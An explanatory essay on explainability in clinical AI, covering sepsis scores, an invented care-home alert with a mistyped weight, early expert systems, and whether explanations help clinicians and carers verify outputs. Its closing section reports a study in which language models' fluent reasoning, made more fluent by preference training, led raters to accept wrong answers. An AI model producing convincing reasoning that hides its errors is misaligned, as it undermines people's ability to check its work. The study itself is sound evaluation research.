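# Explainability as a Safety Risk in Clinical AI: What Explanations Should Let Clinicians and Carers Verify

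## Clinical AI outputs, the people who act on them and the explanations they see

Clinical AI systems turn information about a patient into something a person can act on, such as a risk score, a mark on a scan or a draft medical note. Most use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past cases. Those rules are often too numerous and complex for anyone to follow, so developers commonly accompany the output with an explanation of how or why the system produced it. This work is usually called explainability. It has become a safety matter because manufacturers and hospitals often rely on the explanation to help a doctor, nurse or carer notice when the output is wrong. An explanation can fail to do this, and it can even make a wrong output more convincing.

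Explainability has no settled vocabulary. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) lists more than a dozen overlapping terms and cites a review of 85 papers that found no agreement on what an explanation is. Whichever terms are used, it is important to distinguish showing how a system reached its output from giving someone a good reason to believe it, because a screen can do the first without the second.

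### Four kinds of tool

A risk score is the most compact output. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool for American hospitals, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It uses up to 22 facts from the patient's record (age, vital signs, blood tests) to produce a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk bands from low to very high. The regulator's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024), includes a warning that the score is not a probability, so a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis.

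Some clinical AI software marks its output directly on a scan or slide. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that compared AI-supported reading of breast X-rays with the standard reading by two radiologists. According to the trade outlet AJMC, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked regions of the image, each with its own score from 1 to 98. Pathology software can similarly outline suspicious cells on a slide of a tissue sample.

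The third kind of tool drafts text for the record. Ambient voice tools listen to a consultation and write the note, and other programs condense a long record into a page. The Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), which develops standards for UK care records, accepted in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* that such tools may improve records but cautioned that a draft may misstate what people said, so a clinician still has to review it before saving. The doctor who held the consultation can check the draft from memory, which a nurse who opens the record the next morning can't do.

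Treatment suggestions from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, are the most open-ended of the four. A GP might type in a patient's symptoms, test results and medicines and ask what to prescribe. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* distinguishes tasks in which software flags findings in images from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician has to turn unstructured information into possible diagnoses and a plan. Language models work on the second kind of task. They usually give their answer and the reasons for it in the same paragraph and the same confident tone, so it is hard to tell the output from the explanation.

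### The people who act on the output

A radiologist or pathologist works from the same image as the software and can look directly at the marked spot, often with earlier scans for comparison, but may never have met the patient. GPs and emergency doctors are generalists who know less about any one kind of image or test, but they have the history, the list of medicines and, usually, the patient in front of them. A hospital nurse sees the patient over a whole shift and often receives the alert and decides whether to call a doctor.

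Carers are care workers, relatives or friends who look after a person. Most have no clinical training, but they have known the person for a long time. Moore, Glogowska and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition and management of acute functional decline in older people*, interviewed 25 staff of UK care homes. Many thought that untrained carers were best placed to notice a change in a resident, because carers spent the most time with residents. Thirteen of the 25 were managers and only six were carers or senior carers, so the finding mostly reflects how more senior staff see carers. However, it is consistent with the 2023 review *Recognising and responding to acute deterioration in care home residents*, which found six studies in which staff attributed their ability to spot illness to knowing residents and what was normal for them.

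That knowledge is hard to pass on to a doctor. Staff described residents to Moore and colleagues as "a bit off" or "not themselves", and some struggled to put this in terms a GP would act on. One senior carer was delighted to be able to quote an early warning score of 6 instead. During the pandemic many GPs assessed residents by telephone or video, and some simply accepted the staff's judgement of what was wrong. A doctor who assesses a resident remotely relies mainly on the carer's report of the resident's present state, and any AI output the carer passes on becomes part of that report.

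A relative may know the person better than anyone and notice that she has stopped doing the crossword, but have no access to her record and not know what her blood pressure should be.

Research on AI explanations in healthcare has mostly focused on medically trained users. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 studies in which real users judged explanations from working AI systems. In 75 of these studies, the users mainly had formal medical training. Only three examined how people with experience of a particular health condition dealt with the explanations.

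### The kinds of explanation

Feature attribution assigns each input a contribution to the output. The sample screen in the ImmunoScore summary shows a patient with a score of 92, in the very high band. Below the score is a list of factors raising the risk, including a breathing rate of 63 a minute and an upper blood pressure of 77, and a shorter list of factors lowering it. A separate line records that one blood test, albumin, was unavailable. The factors lowering the risk include a white cell count of 11.5. This looks odd because the count is slightly high, and doctors normally read a raised count as a possible sign of infection. The summary cautions that the relationship between inputs and score may be complex, but a doctor cannot tell from the screen whether this entry reflects something real about such patients or a fault in the model.

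Clinicians seem to find lists like this easy to read. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed the ImmunoScore display to 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians, who interpreted the factors correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. All 30 preferred the version with the factors. Several of the researchers had also worked on the tool. Their main measures were comprehension and the clinicians' own sense of understanding, which don't show whether the list helps anyone reject a wrong score.

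A heat map does for images roughly what attribution does for a table of numbers. For example, a system might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" and place a red patch over the lower left lung to show that this region influenced the label most. The patch can look much like the region marks on a mammogram, but those marks are part of the output and mean that the system has flagged something suspicious there, whereas the heat map explains which part of the image led to the label.

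An explanation can show similar past cases for comparison. A program that classifies a photographed mole as probably harmless might display three earlier photographs that it treats as close matches, each with its laboratory result. The user can then judge whether the moles look alike.

Written rationales and cited sources tend to come from language models. If a GP asks about a urinary infection in an 84-year-old woman, a model might advise against the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, with the written rationale "because her kidney function is low". A cited source would be a link the GP can open to the prescribing guideline page that gives the kidney function threshold.

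Some systems display a confidence score, such as "pneumonia, 87%". The score is the system's estimate of how likely pneumonia is, and it doesn't show the basis for that estimate. Designers often present it alongside explanations, however, and users may treat it as a reason.

The last possibility is a model simple enough to read directly. NEWS2, the early warning score in general use for adult patients across NHS England, gives points for each vital sign outside the normal range. A breathing rate of 22 scores two points, a pulse of 95 scores one and a temperature of 38.4°C scores one, so if everything else is normal, the total is four. Anyone with the chart can check the sum. The drawback of this simplicity is that NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as the 2026 paper *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out,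 and it produces many false alarms. It also may not suit care homes well, because changes in vital signs are not a reliable guide to sudden decline in older people, especially those with chronic illness, according to the 2022 review *Clinical indicators of acute deterioration*.

Attribution is by far the most common type of explanation in the research. Of the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 58 used some form of attribution, while 14 showed example cases and 10 showed rules.

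Explanations of these kinds can also be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. The ImmunoScore has both. The factor list on the screen is local. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues published a global explanation, a chart ranking all 22 inputs by their average influence across the 2,366 patients whose data trained the model. Sodium is eighteenth in that chart but fourth in the sample screen's list of factors raising the patient's risk. Both rankings can be right, because an input with little influence on average may matter a great deal for one patient. Clinicians at the bedside mostly see local explanations. Of the 82 studies, 69 used only local explanations, four used only global ones, and nine used both.

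The other distinction is whether the explanation is the model itself or is produced afterwards. The NEWS2 chart is the model, so it needs no separate explanation. The ImmunoScore averages the results of 1,000 decision trees, each a branching series of simple questions. With patience, a reader could follow one tree but not all 1,000 at once, so a second calculation produces the list of factors afterwards. Computer scientists call this a post-hoc explanation. Unlike the NEWS2 chart, it can misdescribe the model because it is calculated separately.

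### An invented example: the care-home alert

Mrs Hale is 86, has heart failure and lives in a residential home with no nurse on the staff. Every morning a program reads her care record and estimates her risk of deterioration over the next day from her age, her weekly weight, her vital signs, how much she has eaten and drunk, her toileting and the staff's notes. The 2024 study *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* defines clinical deterioration as a move to a worse state of health that raises the risk of adverse events and death. The program gives a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more triggers an alert.

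On Tuesday the score is 78. The care worker's tablet displays "High risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours", followed by three factors in order of influence:

- weight down 6.2 kg in a week
- less than half of meals eaten on two of the last three days
- pulse 92, above her usual 80

The weight is wrong because someone typed 52.4 kg on Monday when the scales read 58.4 kg. Mrs Hale had weighed 58.6 kg the week before. The other two factors are accurate. With the correct weight, the program would have given a score of 34 and raised no alert. Mrs Hale is no more ill than she was last week, and her NEWS2 score that morning is 1, for her pulse.

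The care worker helped Mrs Hale dress an hour ago and noticed no change in how her clothes fitted. He could weigh her again in five minutes. He does not know what a loss of six kilos would mean medically, and he rings the GP. The GP sees the same alert alongside the medical record, which shows that ten days ago she raised Mrs Hale's dose of diuretics, tablets that make the body shed fluid. Six kilos is a lot, but the tablets would account for a fall in weight, so the explanation makes sense to her.

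Such systems exist, at least in research. In *No More False Alert*, Kaneko and Inoue (2026) trained a model on the daily records of 247 residents of a Japanese nursing home to predict whether staff would note symptoms such as fever or nausea the next day. Only about 1% of days had such symptoms, which makes prediction hard. On the test records, their best version raised 85 alerts, of which 11 were correct, and missed roughly 240 days on which residents had symptoms. A home with 50 residents would see about one alert every five days. Carers using a tool with that record should expect most alerts to be false even when every input is correct, so they would badly need a way to tell which alerts are correct.

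### The terms of safety work

Harm is injury or damage to a patient's health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. In Mrs Hale's case, the hazard is an alert based on a mistyped weight. If the GP concludes that the diuretics have dehydrated Mrs Hale and cuts the dose, fluid may build up again and leave Mrs Hale breathless, which would be the harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

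A risk control makes a hazard less likely or its harm less severe. For example, the home's software could reject any weight that differs sharply from the last one until somebody repeats the measurement. A manufacturer might also list the explanation itself as a control, assuming that a person who sees "weight down 6.2 kg" will question it. The hazard log records the hazards, their causes, the controls and the risk that remains.

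When the US regulator, the FDA (2024), authorised the ImmunoScore, it listed poor or missing input data and overreliance on the device among the risks to health. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is one cause of overreliance. The GP would show this bias if she changed the dose because of the alert without asking anyone to weigh Mrs Hale again.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A case for the alert in a hospital ward, where a nurse can examine the patient at once, would not hold in a home with no nurse in the building. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* confirms that the standard requiring organisations that use health software to manage such risks also covers social care providers. It acknowledges that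 neither this standard nor its counterpart for manufacturers deals adequately with AI.

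## Explaining an output and justifying it

A GP looking at Mrs Hale's alert might ask why the program gave Mrs Hale a score of 78, and why anyone should believe that she is about to deteriorate. The factors on the screen explain the score accurately, because the mistyped weight did raise it. But they are not a good reason to believe the alert, because Mrs Hale has not lost six kilos.

An explanation answers only the GP's question about the score. A justification is a reason or evidence for accepting the output as correct, whatever process produced it. It can come from checking the patient (weighing Mrs Hale again, for example), from medical knowledge, or from a record of the tool being right about similar people. A justified output can still be wrong. Good tests are sometimes wrong too, and a doctor who relied on one may still have acted reasonably.

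### Four combinations

Some outputs have both an explanation and a justification. Suppose a hospital's prescribing program recommends a lower dose of digoxin, a heart drug, for a man whose potassium level is low. The program follows a written rule and displays it, so the pharmacist knows why the recommendation appeared. She also has good reason to accept it, because the laboratory has confirmed the potassium result and low potassium makes digoxin more likely to cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

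The best-known example of an output that can be explained but not justified comes from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues on predicting deaths from pneumonia. As Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues retell it, the model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma or chronic lung disease. These patients did die less often in the training records, because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care and treat them aggressively. But the model was meant to estimate risk before treatment, to help decide whom to admit. Its low estimates would have counted against admitting some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

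Caruana's team favoured a type of model that shows how much each factor raises or lowers the predicted risk. The explanation was therefore complete. It showed that the predicted risk was lower because the patient had asthma, but this did not justify sending anyone home. Whether a score is justified depends on its use, and the same score would have been justified for predicting who would die under the care that hospitals already gave. The explanation still had some value, because a doctor who saw the entry for asthma would know that something was wrong, although a relative with no medical training might not.

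The opposite could happen at an eye clinic. Suppose a program examines retinal photographs of people with diabetes and returns either "refer" or "do not refer". It gives no reasons, and nobody can follow its calculations. But researchers have tested it on thousands of patients at similar clinics with the same camera, and it misses fewer cases of eye disease than the clinic's usual staff do. The nurse who books the referral can therefore justify the output but not explain it.

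The remaining case is an output with neither an explanation nor a justification. A woman photographs a sore on her father's heel, and a phone app returns "healing normally". The app gives no reasons and nobody has tested it on heel sores, so she has no more reason to believe it than before she opened it.

### MYCIN, XPLAIN and the missing medical reasons

Programmers encountered this distinction long before machine learning became common. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. When it asked a question, a doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would print the rule it was trying to apply.

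Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts the user to say whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. When the user types WHY several times, MYCIN displays a chain of rules. The user's answer helps establish whether the patient's immune system is suppressed, which helps establish whether the patient has had steroids, which helps identify the bacteria causing the patient's meningitis. The last rule links steroids to E. coli and two other bacteria. The reason for that link is that steroids weaken the immune response and allow bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection, but MYCIN did not contain this reason.

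Clancey noticed the gap when trying to use MYCIN to teach medical students. One of its rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A student could learn the rule without finding out that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It tried rules in the order people had entered them, and that order was often the true reason it asked one question before another.

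*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes the same problem in a program that advised on digitalis, the family of drugs that includes digoxin. The right dose is hard to find because too much is poisonous and some patients are more sensitive than others. The program's explanations were close to a translation of its code. For a patient with high calcium, it would report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list. It could not give the reason, which is that high calcium makes the heart more vulnerable to the drug.

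In 1979 Swartout had medical students and more senior trainees try the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction in the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was due to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The programmers had needed such knowledge to write the program, but the program could run without it, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The editors who reprinted Swartout's paper credit the program with excellent performance in adjusting doses. That record gave a doctor some justification for following its advice, even when it couldn't supply a medical reason.

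Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the digitalis program itself. XPLAIN started from medical facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can be fatal. It also used general principles, such as giving less of a drug to patients whose condition worsens the drug's harmful effects. It combined these into working code and recorded every step. When a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN went back through the record and printed the medical reason and the principle.

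Because the code came from these reasons, XPLAIN's account of the program was faithful as well as medically informative. This is difficult to do with machine learning, because nobody writes down a medical reason for the rules the program derives. A language model can write a medical reason for almost any advice, but that reason may have played no part in producing the advice.

Human experts have a similar problem. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't. Some reasons doctors do give are wrong. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful.

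### The argument from proven accuracy

If doctors can treat patients well using rules they can't justify from first principles, perhaps it is unreasonable to demand more of a program. Several writers have developed this thought into an argument that good evidence of accuracy is enough. Its premises are roughly as follows:

1. Doctors already use treatments that work without knowing how they work.
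2. If a tool is right more often than the alternatives, a doctor has enough reason to accept its output for today's patient.
3. The explanations now available add little to that reason.
4. Insisting on explanations would make tools less accurate or delay their use.

The philosopher Alex John London put forward an influential version of this argument in 2019. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, summarise his position as putting accuracy ahead of reasons, because demanding explanations could hold back systems that would benefit patients. Later writers have defended parts of the argument, usually with limits on where it applies.

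### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London's comparison with the rest of medicine has a lot of support. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sailors who ate citrus fruit to prevent scurvy before anyone knew why it worked. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues add general anaesthetics, which doctors used for many years without knowing exactly how the drugs cause unconsciousness.

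A convincing reason can also mislead doctors. Dopamine makes patients produce more urine, so doctors used to give it to protect the kidneys. Pierce and colleagues recount that randomised trials later associated it with more kidney injury and more deaths. The trials were a better guide than the doctors' good account of why dopamine should work.

However, programs differ from drugs in relevant ways. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many programs change as they receive new data. *Putting explainable AI in context* adds that machine learning often provides the diagnosis itself, and that it picks up correlations without distinguishing relevant ones from accidental ones. The paper treats this as a risk that other medical technologies don't pose.

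A defender of the argument can reply that these are reasons to test programs more often. A manufacturer could also stop a program from changing between tests. I think the defender is right in principle, because evidence that something works can justify using it when nobody knows the mechanism.

 A trial covers only the version of the program that the researchers tested, though, and only the kinds of patients who took part.

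### From average accuracy to this patient

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the fullest defence of relying on a tool's record. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a doctor may believe the output of a program nobody can follow if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four signs of reliability: developers have checked the program against known answers and real data, its results don't depend on quirks of its design, it has a history of successful use, and experts have endorsed it. Pierce and colleagues similarly hold that accuracy is usually enough for the patient being treated now. They argue that a doctor would be justified in using a tool that was more accurate than anything else available, even if the theory behind it turned out to be mistaken.

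Accuracy is an average, so it can hide poor results in some groups of patients. Suppose the eye program is right for 920 of 1,000 patients, or 92%. Of the 1,000, 900 have clear lenses, and the program is right for 855 of them (95%). The other 100 have cataracts, which cloud the photograph, and it is right for only 65. A nurse who relies on the overall figure will trust the program far too much when the patient has a cataract. Pierce and colleagues accept that accuracy can justify using a tool across a whole group but can't reveal an error about one patient.

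The average may also change from one hospital to another. Pierce and colleagues imagine a program that classifies lung disease partly by the type of X-ray machine. It might work well until a hospital with different machines adopts it. Véliz and colleagues describe a program that correctly diagnoses serious cancer more often among people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the program may begin to overdiagnose them. The resulting unnecessary operations would be hard to spot, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like one whose treatment worked.

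It may even be unclear what a program's accuracy refers to. A review that Pierce and colleagues cite found that models predicting acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, used 44 definitions of it. Most were said to use the same standard definition, but many left out urine output, the part of that definition that best predicts how patients will fare. A doctor could read "acute kidney injury, high risk", look up the model's excellent accuracy and still be wrong about what it had predicted.

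The usual reply is to limit each tool to tasks on which researchers have tested it, and to keep testing. London recommends such limits, and Pierce and colleagues agree. Local tests would probably catch the X-ray problem, and regular ones might catch the factory problem. But the nurse could not learn from them which of her patients are among the 8% whom the program gets wrong. For that she needs information about the individual case, though not necessarily an explanation of the output. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues mention a program that distinguishes harmless moles from melanoma well, as long as the photograph is good. A doctor who knows this can disregard the output when the picture is blurred, without understanding any of the mathematics.

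### When the doctor disagrees

A doctor who disagrees with a reliable tool has to decide whether to override it. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question about 100 patients, the tool is right about 90, the doctor is right about 85, and both are right about 80. Then only the tool is right about 10 patients and only the doctor is right about five, so they disagree about 15. In those 15 cases, the doctor would do better by always deferring to the tool than by always keeping to her own view.

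On any yes-or-no question, whichever of the doctor and the AI is more accurate overall is also right in most of their disagreements. But if the doctor always defers to the AI, she accepts five errors that she would have avoided. If she could tell in which disagreements the AI was wrong, she would be right about 95 patients. An explanation is useful here only if it helps her do that, and repeating a blood test or examining the patient again might help just as much.

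Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors should not blindly follow a program, even a reliable one. In their main example, a program estimates that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups are trying to be safe, and both can accept the program's estimate. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a program's reliability justifies believing its output but does not by itself justify acting on it. This conclusion is useful when doctors disagree about what to do, but less so when a doctor thinks the estimate itself is wrong, because she needs evidence about this baby.

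In an interview study that Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite, doctors wanted fuller explanations when a model's prediction conflicted with their own judgement. Véliz and colleagues suggest that being able to retrace a recommendation might protect doctors from trusting a program too much, but they treat this as an open question, which only experiments with doctors can settle.

### What patients are owed

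Patients may want reasons even when the tool is right. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program whose chemotherapy recommendation could depend on hidden judgements about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. If neither doctor nor patient can see these judgements, the patient can't object to them, and it is doubtful that she has given informed consent.

Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem comes from offering only one treatment, and that a program could instead rank several and list the risks and side effects of each. The doctor would then discuss the treatments with the patient and would not need to explain the program. This deals with much of the problem, but a ranking can also depend on hidden values. A patient who wants comfort more than extra months of life needs to know whether the ranking gives more weight to comfort or to survival.

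The reply works less well when a hospital has to choose between patients. *"Just" accuracy?* argues, against London, that procedural fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources. If two people need the last intensive care bed, telling the one who doesn't get it that the program is usually accurate does not explain why his claim was weaker. Without that explanation, he can't point out a mistake in his record or challenge the criterion.

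A heat map or list of factors may not satisfy a patient. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. In earlier work, described by Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, they proposed that patients should be able to contest a decision by asking about the use of their data, possible bias, the system's performance and its role in the decision. Most of these questions are about how the hospital uses the system, so even a perfect explanation of one output would not answer them.

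### Whether explanations add anything, and what they cost

Two main arguments support the premise that current explanations add little. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that existing methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias that people expect of them in decisions about individual patients. Durán and Jongsma make a more abstract argument. A heat map comes from a second program meant to show how the first one works. Unless the doctor has grounds to trust the second program, she is still relying on something she can't check.

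This second defence applies to post-hoc explanations but not to NEWS2, which needs no second program. Véliz and colleagues also notice that Durán and Jongsma present transparency as unnecessary for trusting a program but elsewhere in the same paper call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

Whether explanations reduce accuracy depends on the task. Mattioli and Pelillo report recent work in which readable models matched the best opaque ones and exposed hidden flaws in them. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautions against requiring explanations, noting that opaque models may perform better on very complex data such as images. The loss of accuracy could therefore be real for a program that reads scans but small for one that works from a dozen vital signs.

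The argument from accuracy still supports using a tool without explanations, but only when researchers have tested it on the same task in a similar setting and somebody can check doubtful cases. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks explanations. Pierce and colleagues add that researchers should keep looking for causes even when a tool is accurate, because future patients will benefit from knowing why some people respond to a treatment and others don't.

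### Verification and permitted evidence

Two papers from 2026 seek to justify outputs by means other than explaining them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should move from explaining opaque systems to verifying them, with qualified experts systematically testing a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. The paper argues that an explanation from a second, simpler model must be unfaithful to some degree, or its faithfulness must be unknown, because if it were completely faithful, the original would no longer be opaque.

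That dilemma is a little too simple, because a partial account can be accurate about what a reader needs to know, as the alert was when it listed Mrs Hale's weight. Expert verification would also have had limited value that morning. The home could have learned from it how often such alerts are right, but the care worker would still have needed to weigh Mrs Hale.

*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a decision-support system's rules before anyone uses them. The software it describes sorts genetic variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. People write the sorting rules in a restricted programming language and label each piece of evidence by its purpose, its field of knowledge, its biological scale and the method that produced it. A second set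 of rules specifies which kinds of evidence each step may use, and a computer checks that the sorting rules comply.

In their demonstration, the rules reduced about 5.6 million variants to 55 that might cause harm. The software can show each variant's path through the rules. One variant, in the gene OBSCN, passed 13 steps without a decision, including tests for poor data quality and for being common in the population. The fourteenth step selected it because of its inheritance pattern. If a programmer had replaced the evidence about how common that variant was with a measure of the whole gene, but still labelled it as evidence about the variant, the check would have failed before the software processed any data.

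Like XPLAIN, this method deals with the medical basis of a rule before a patient is involved. It might have caught the asthma problem if someone had labelled the death records as outcomes after treatment and barred such evidence from decisions about who needs treatment. But people have to think of the right labels and restrictions, and the decision logic has to be in the form of rules. Bouzinier and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, tested on benchmark data but not in a working clinic. It also checks the kind of evidence but not whether the evidence is true. Mrs Hale's mistyped 52.4 kg would have passed, because a resident's weekly weight is appropriate evidence for predicting deterioration.

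## What a clinician or carer should be able to check

The alert listed a six-kilo weight loss for Mrs Hale, which the care worker can check by weighing her again. If the screen had shown only "78, high risk", he would have had to judge her whole condition himself, which he isn't trained to do.

Verifiability is the degree to which an explanation helps its reader tell right outputs from wrong ones. It depends on the reader as well as the explanation. For example, a blood result that lets a GP reject a bad prescription in ten seconds may mean nothing to the patient's son.

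### Checking an answer instead of working it out

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They give the example of a program that reports whether a maze has a way through. If it reports that there is one but gives no explanation, the person using it must either trust the program or solve the maze herself. If the program draws its route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. She then has to solve only the mazes where the program's route fails.

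This works because checking the steps to an answer is much quicker than finding them. Suppose a pharmacist needs ten minutes to work out a complicated dose, and a program gets such doses right 80% of the time. If she checks every dose and reworks the wrong ones, the reworking adds an average of two minutes per dose, so checking saves time only if it takes less than eight minutes. If the program were right half the time, the limit would be five minutes. Both limits assume that she catches every error.

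Fok and Weld's standard of success is demanding, because the person and the AI together must do better than either would alone. They list 29 results from earlier studies and classify the explanations in five of them as allowing verification. All five met the standard. Of the other 24 results, three met it, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores met it too.

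The five successes involved trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The only medical task on the list, choosing treatment for sepsis, was among the failures. Fok and Weld also classified the explanations after the results were public, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

They give two reasons why lists of factors usually fail. The AI may make a bad decision for a credible reason, as when the GP saw weight loss that the diuretics could explain. The output may also be right even though the explanation looks wrong. A doctor who rejected the ImmunoScore's 92 because of the odd white cell entry might dismiss a real case of sepsis.

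The same kind of explanation can let a reader check one answer but not another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia settles where Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases in a film review don't settle whether the critic liked the film, because the rest of the review may express the opposite view. Similarly, a highlighted line in a hospital letter can show that someone recorded a penicillin allergy, but the highlighted phrases "tired" and "off her food" can't show that a patient is depressed.

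Recommendations are harder to check than facts. Fok and Weld imagine a program that picks the nearest of three exits from a maze and draws the route to it. They predict that the drawing would not help a person check the choice, because the person would need to see the routes to all three exits. An antibiotic recommendation is hard to check for the same reason, since every reason given for the drug may be true even if another drug would be better.

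### Objections and limits

Fok and Weld say that most research has had aims other than helping people judge answers, such as readable models and faithful explanations. This is their reply to the objection that the theory can sound obvious, since people will of course judge answers better when something helps them do so. The reply is fair, because many of the explanations they list describe how the model works and leave the reader to solve the problem again.

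Some checks can show that the support for a conclusion is faulty without showing that the conclusion is false. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, there may still be another way through. Similarly, the mistyped weight removes the main support for Mrs Hale's alert, but she may still be unwell.

Chance is a bigger difficulty in medicine. Nobody can verify this morning whether Mrs Hale will deteriorate by tomorrow, and even when a 30% risk estimate is correct, the patient usually won't deteriorate. Fok and Weld accept that chance limits the value of verification. The reader of a risk score can still check whether the estimate uses the right facts and suits this kind of patient.

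A person who rejects an output still has to decide what to do instead. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly but explains itself so well that people always know when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with this AI (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%), while someone who is right 50% of the time would reach only 55%. Both catch every error, so the difference comes from how often they know the right answer themselves. A care worker who correctly rejects an alert may likewise not know why a resident has lost her appetite.

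The argument also applies only to single decisions. An explanation that no doctor can use at the bedside may still help a developer find a fault, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia model. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability, because even an unfaithful rationale is useful if it leads the GP to a decisive blood result.

### A measure of verifiability

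Language models can write fluent reasons for both right and wrong answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of error verifiability, which is whether those reasons help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

A rater, who can be a person or another language model, judges whether an answer is correct. One judgement uses the answer alone and another uses the answer with the model's written reasoning. The measure divides the answers into four groups:

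- right answers that the rater accepted without the reasoning
- right answers that the rater rejected without it
- wrong answers that the rater accepted without it
- wrong answers that the rater rejected without it

The researchers calculate the share of correct verdicts in each group once the reasoning is visible. The score is the average of the four shares.

This averaging stops a rater from scoring well by agreeing with everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but catches no errors. On the balanced measure, that rater gets 1 for both groups of right answers and 0 for both groups of wrong ones, which averages to 0.5 out of a possible 1.

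Zhu and colleagues tested seven language models on 200 questions from each of two mathematics sets and three factual sets, with three other language models as raters. One of the seven, DeepSeek-V3, got 96% of school arithmetic problems right but scored only 0.57 for verifiability. When the raters saw its reasoning, they recognised at least 95% of the right answers, both among those they had previously accepted and among those they had previously rejected. They caught 7% of the wrong answers they had previously accepted and only 26% of those they had previously rejected.

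Seeing the reasoning seems to have led the raters away from correct verdicts. But the study design may explain part of the drop, because the raters could write out their own thinking when they saw only the answer but had to reply at once when they saw the reasoning. The percentages are also rough, because the model was right 96% of the time and so gave the raters few wrong answers to judge.

More accurate models generally had lower scores. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception, with 90% accuracy on competition mathematics and the highest score on that set, 0.83. Training a model on people's preferences between answers also seemed to make some errors harder to spot. In one small model, the share of previously accepted arithmetic errors that raters caught fell from 72% to 60% after this training. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made the reasoning behind wrong answers more fluent.

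They also asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. The difference could easily be chance in such a small group, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped.

The researchers then rewrote the reasoning without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler wording all lowered the scores on school arithmetic and had inconsistent effects elsewhere. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain typically changed the score by less than 0.02, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

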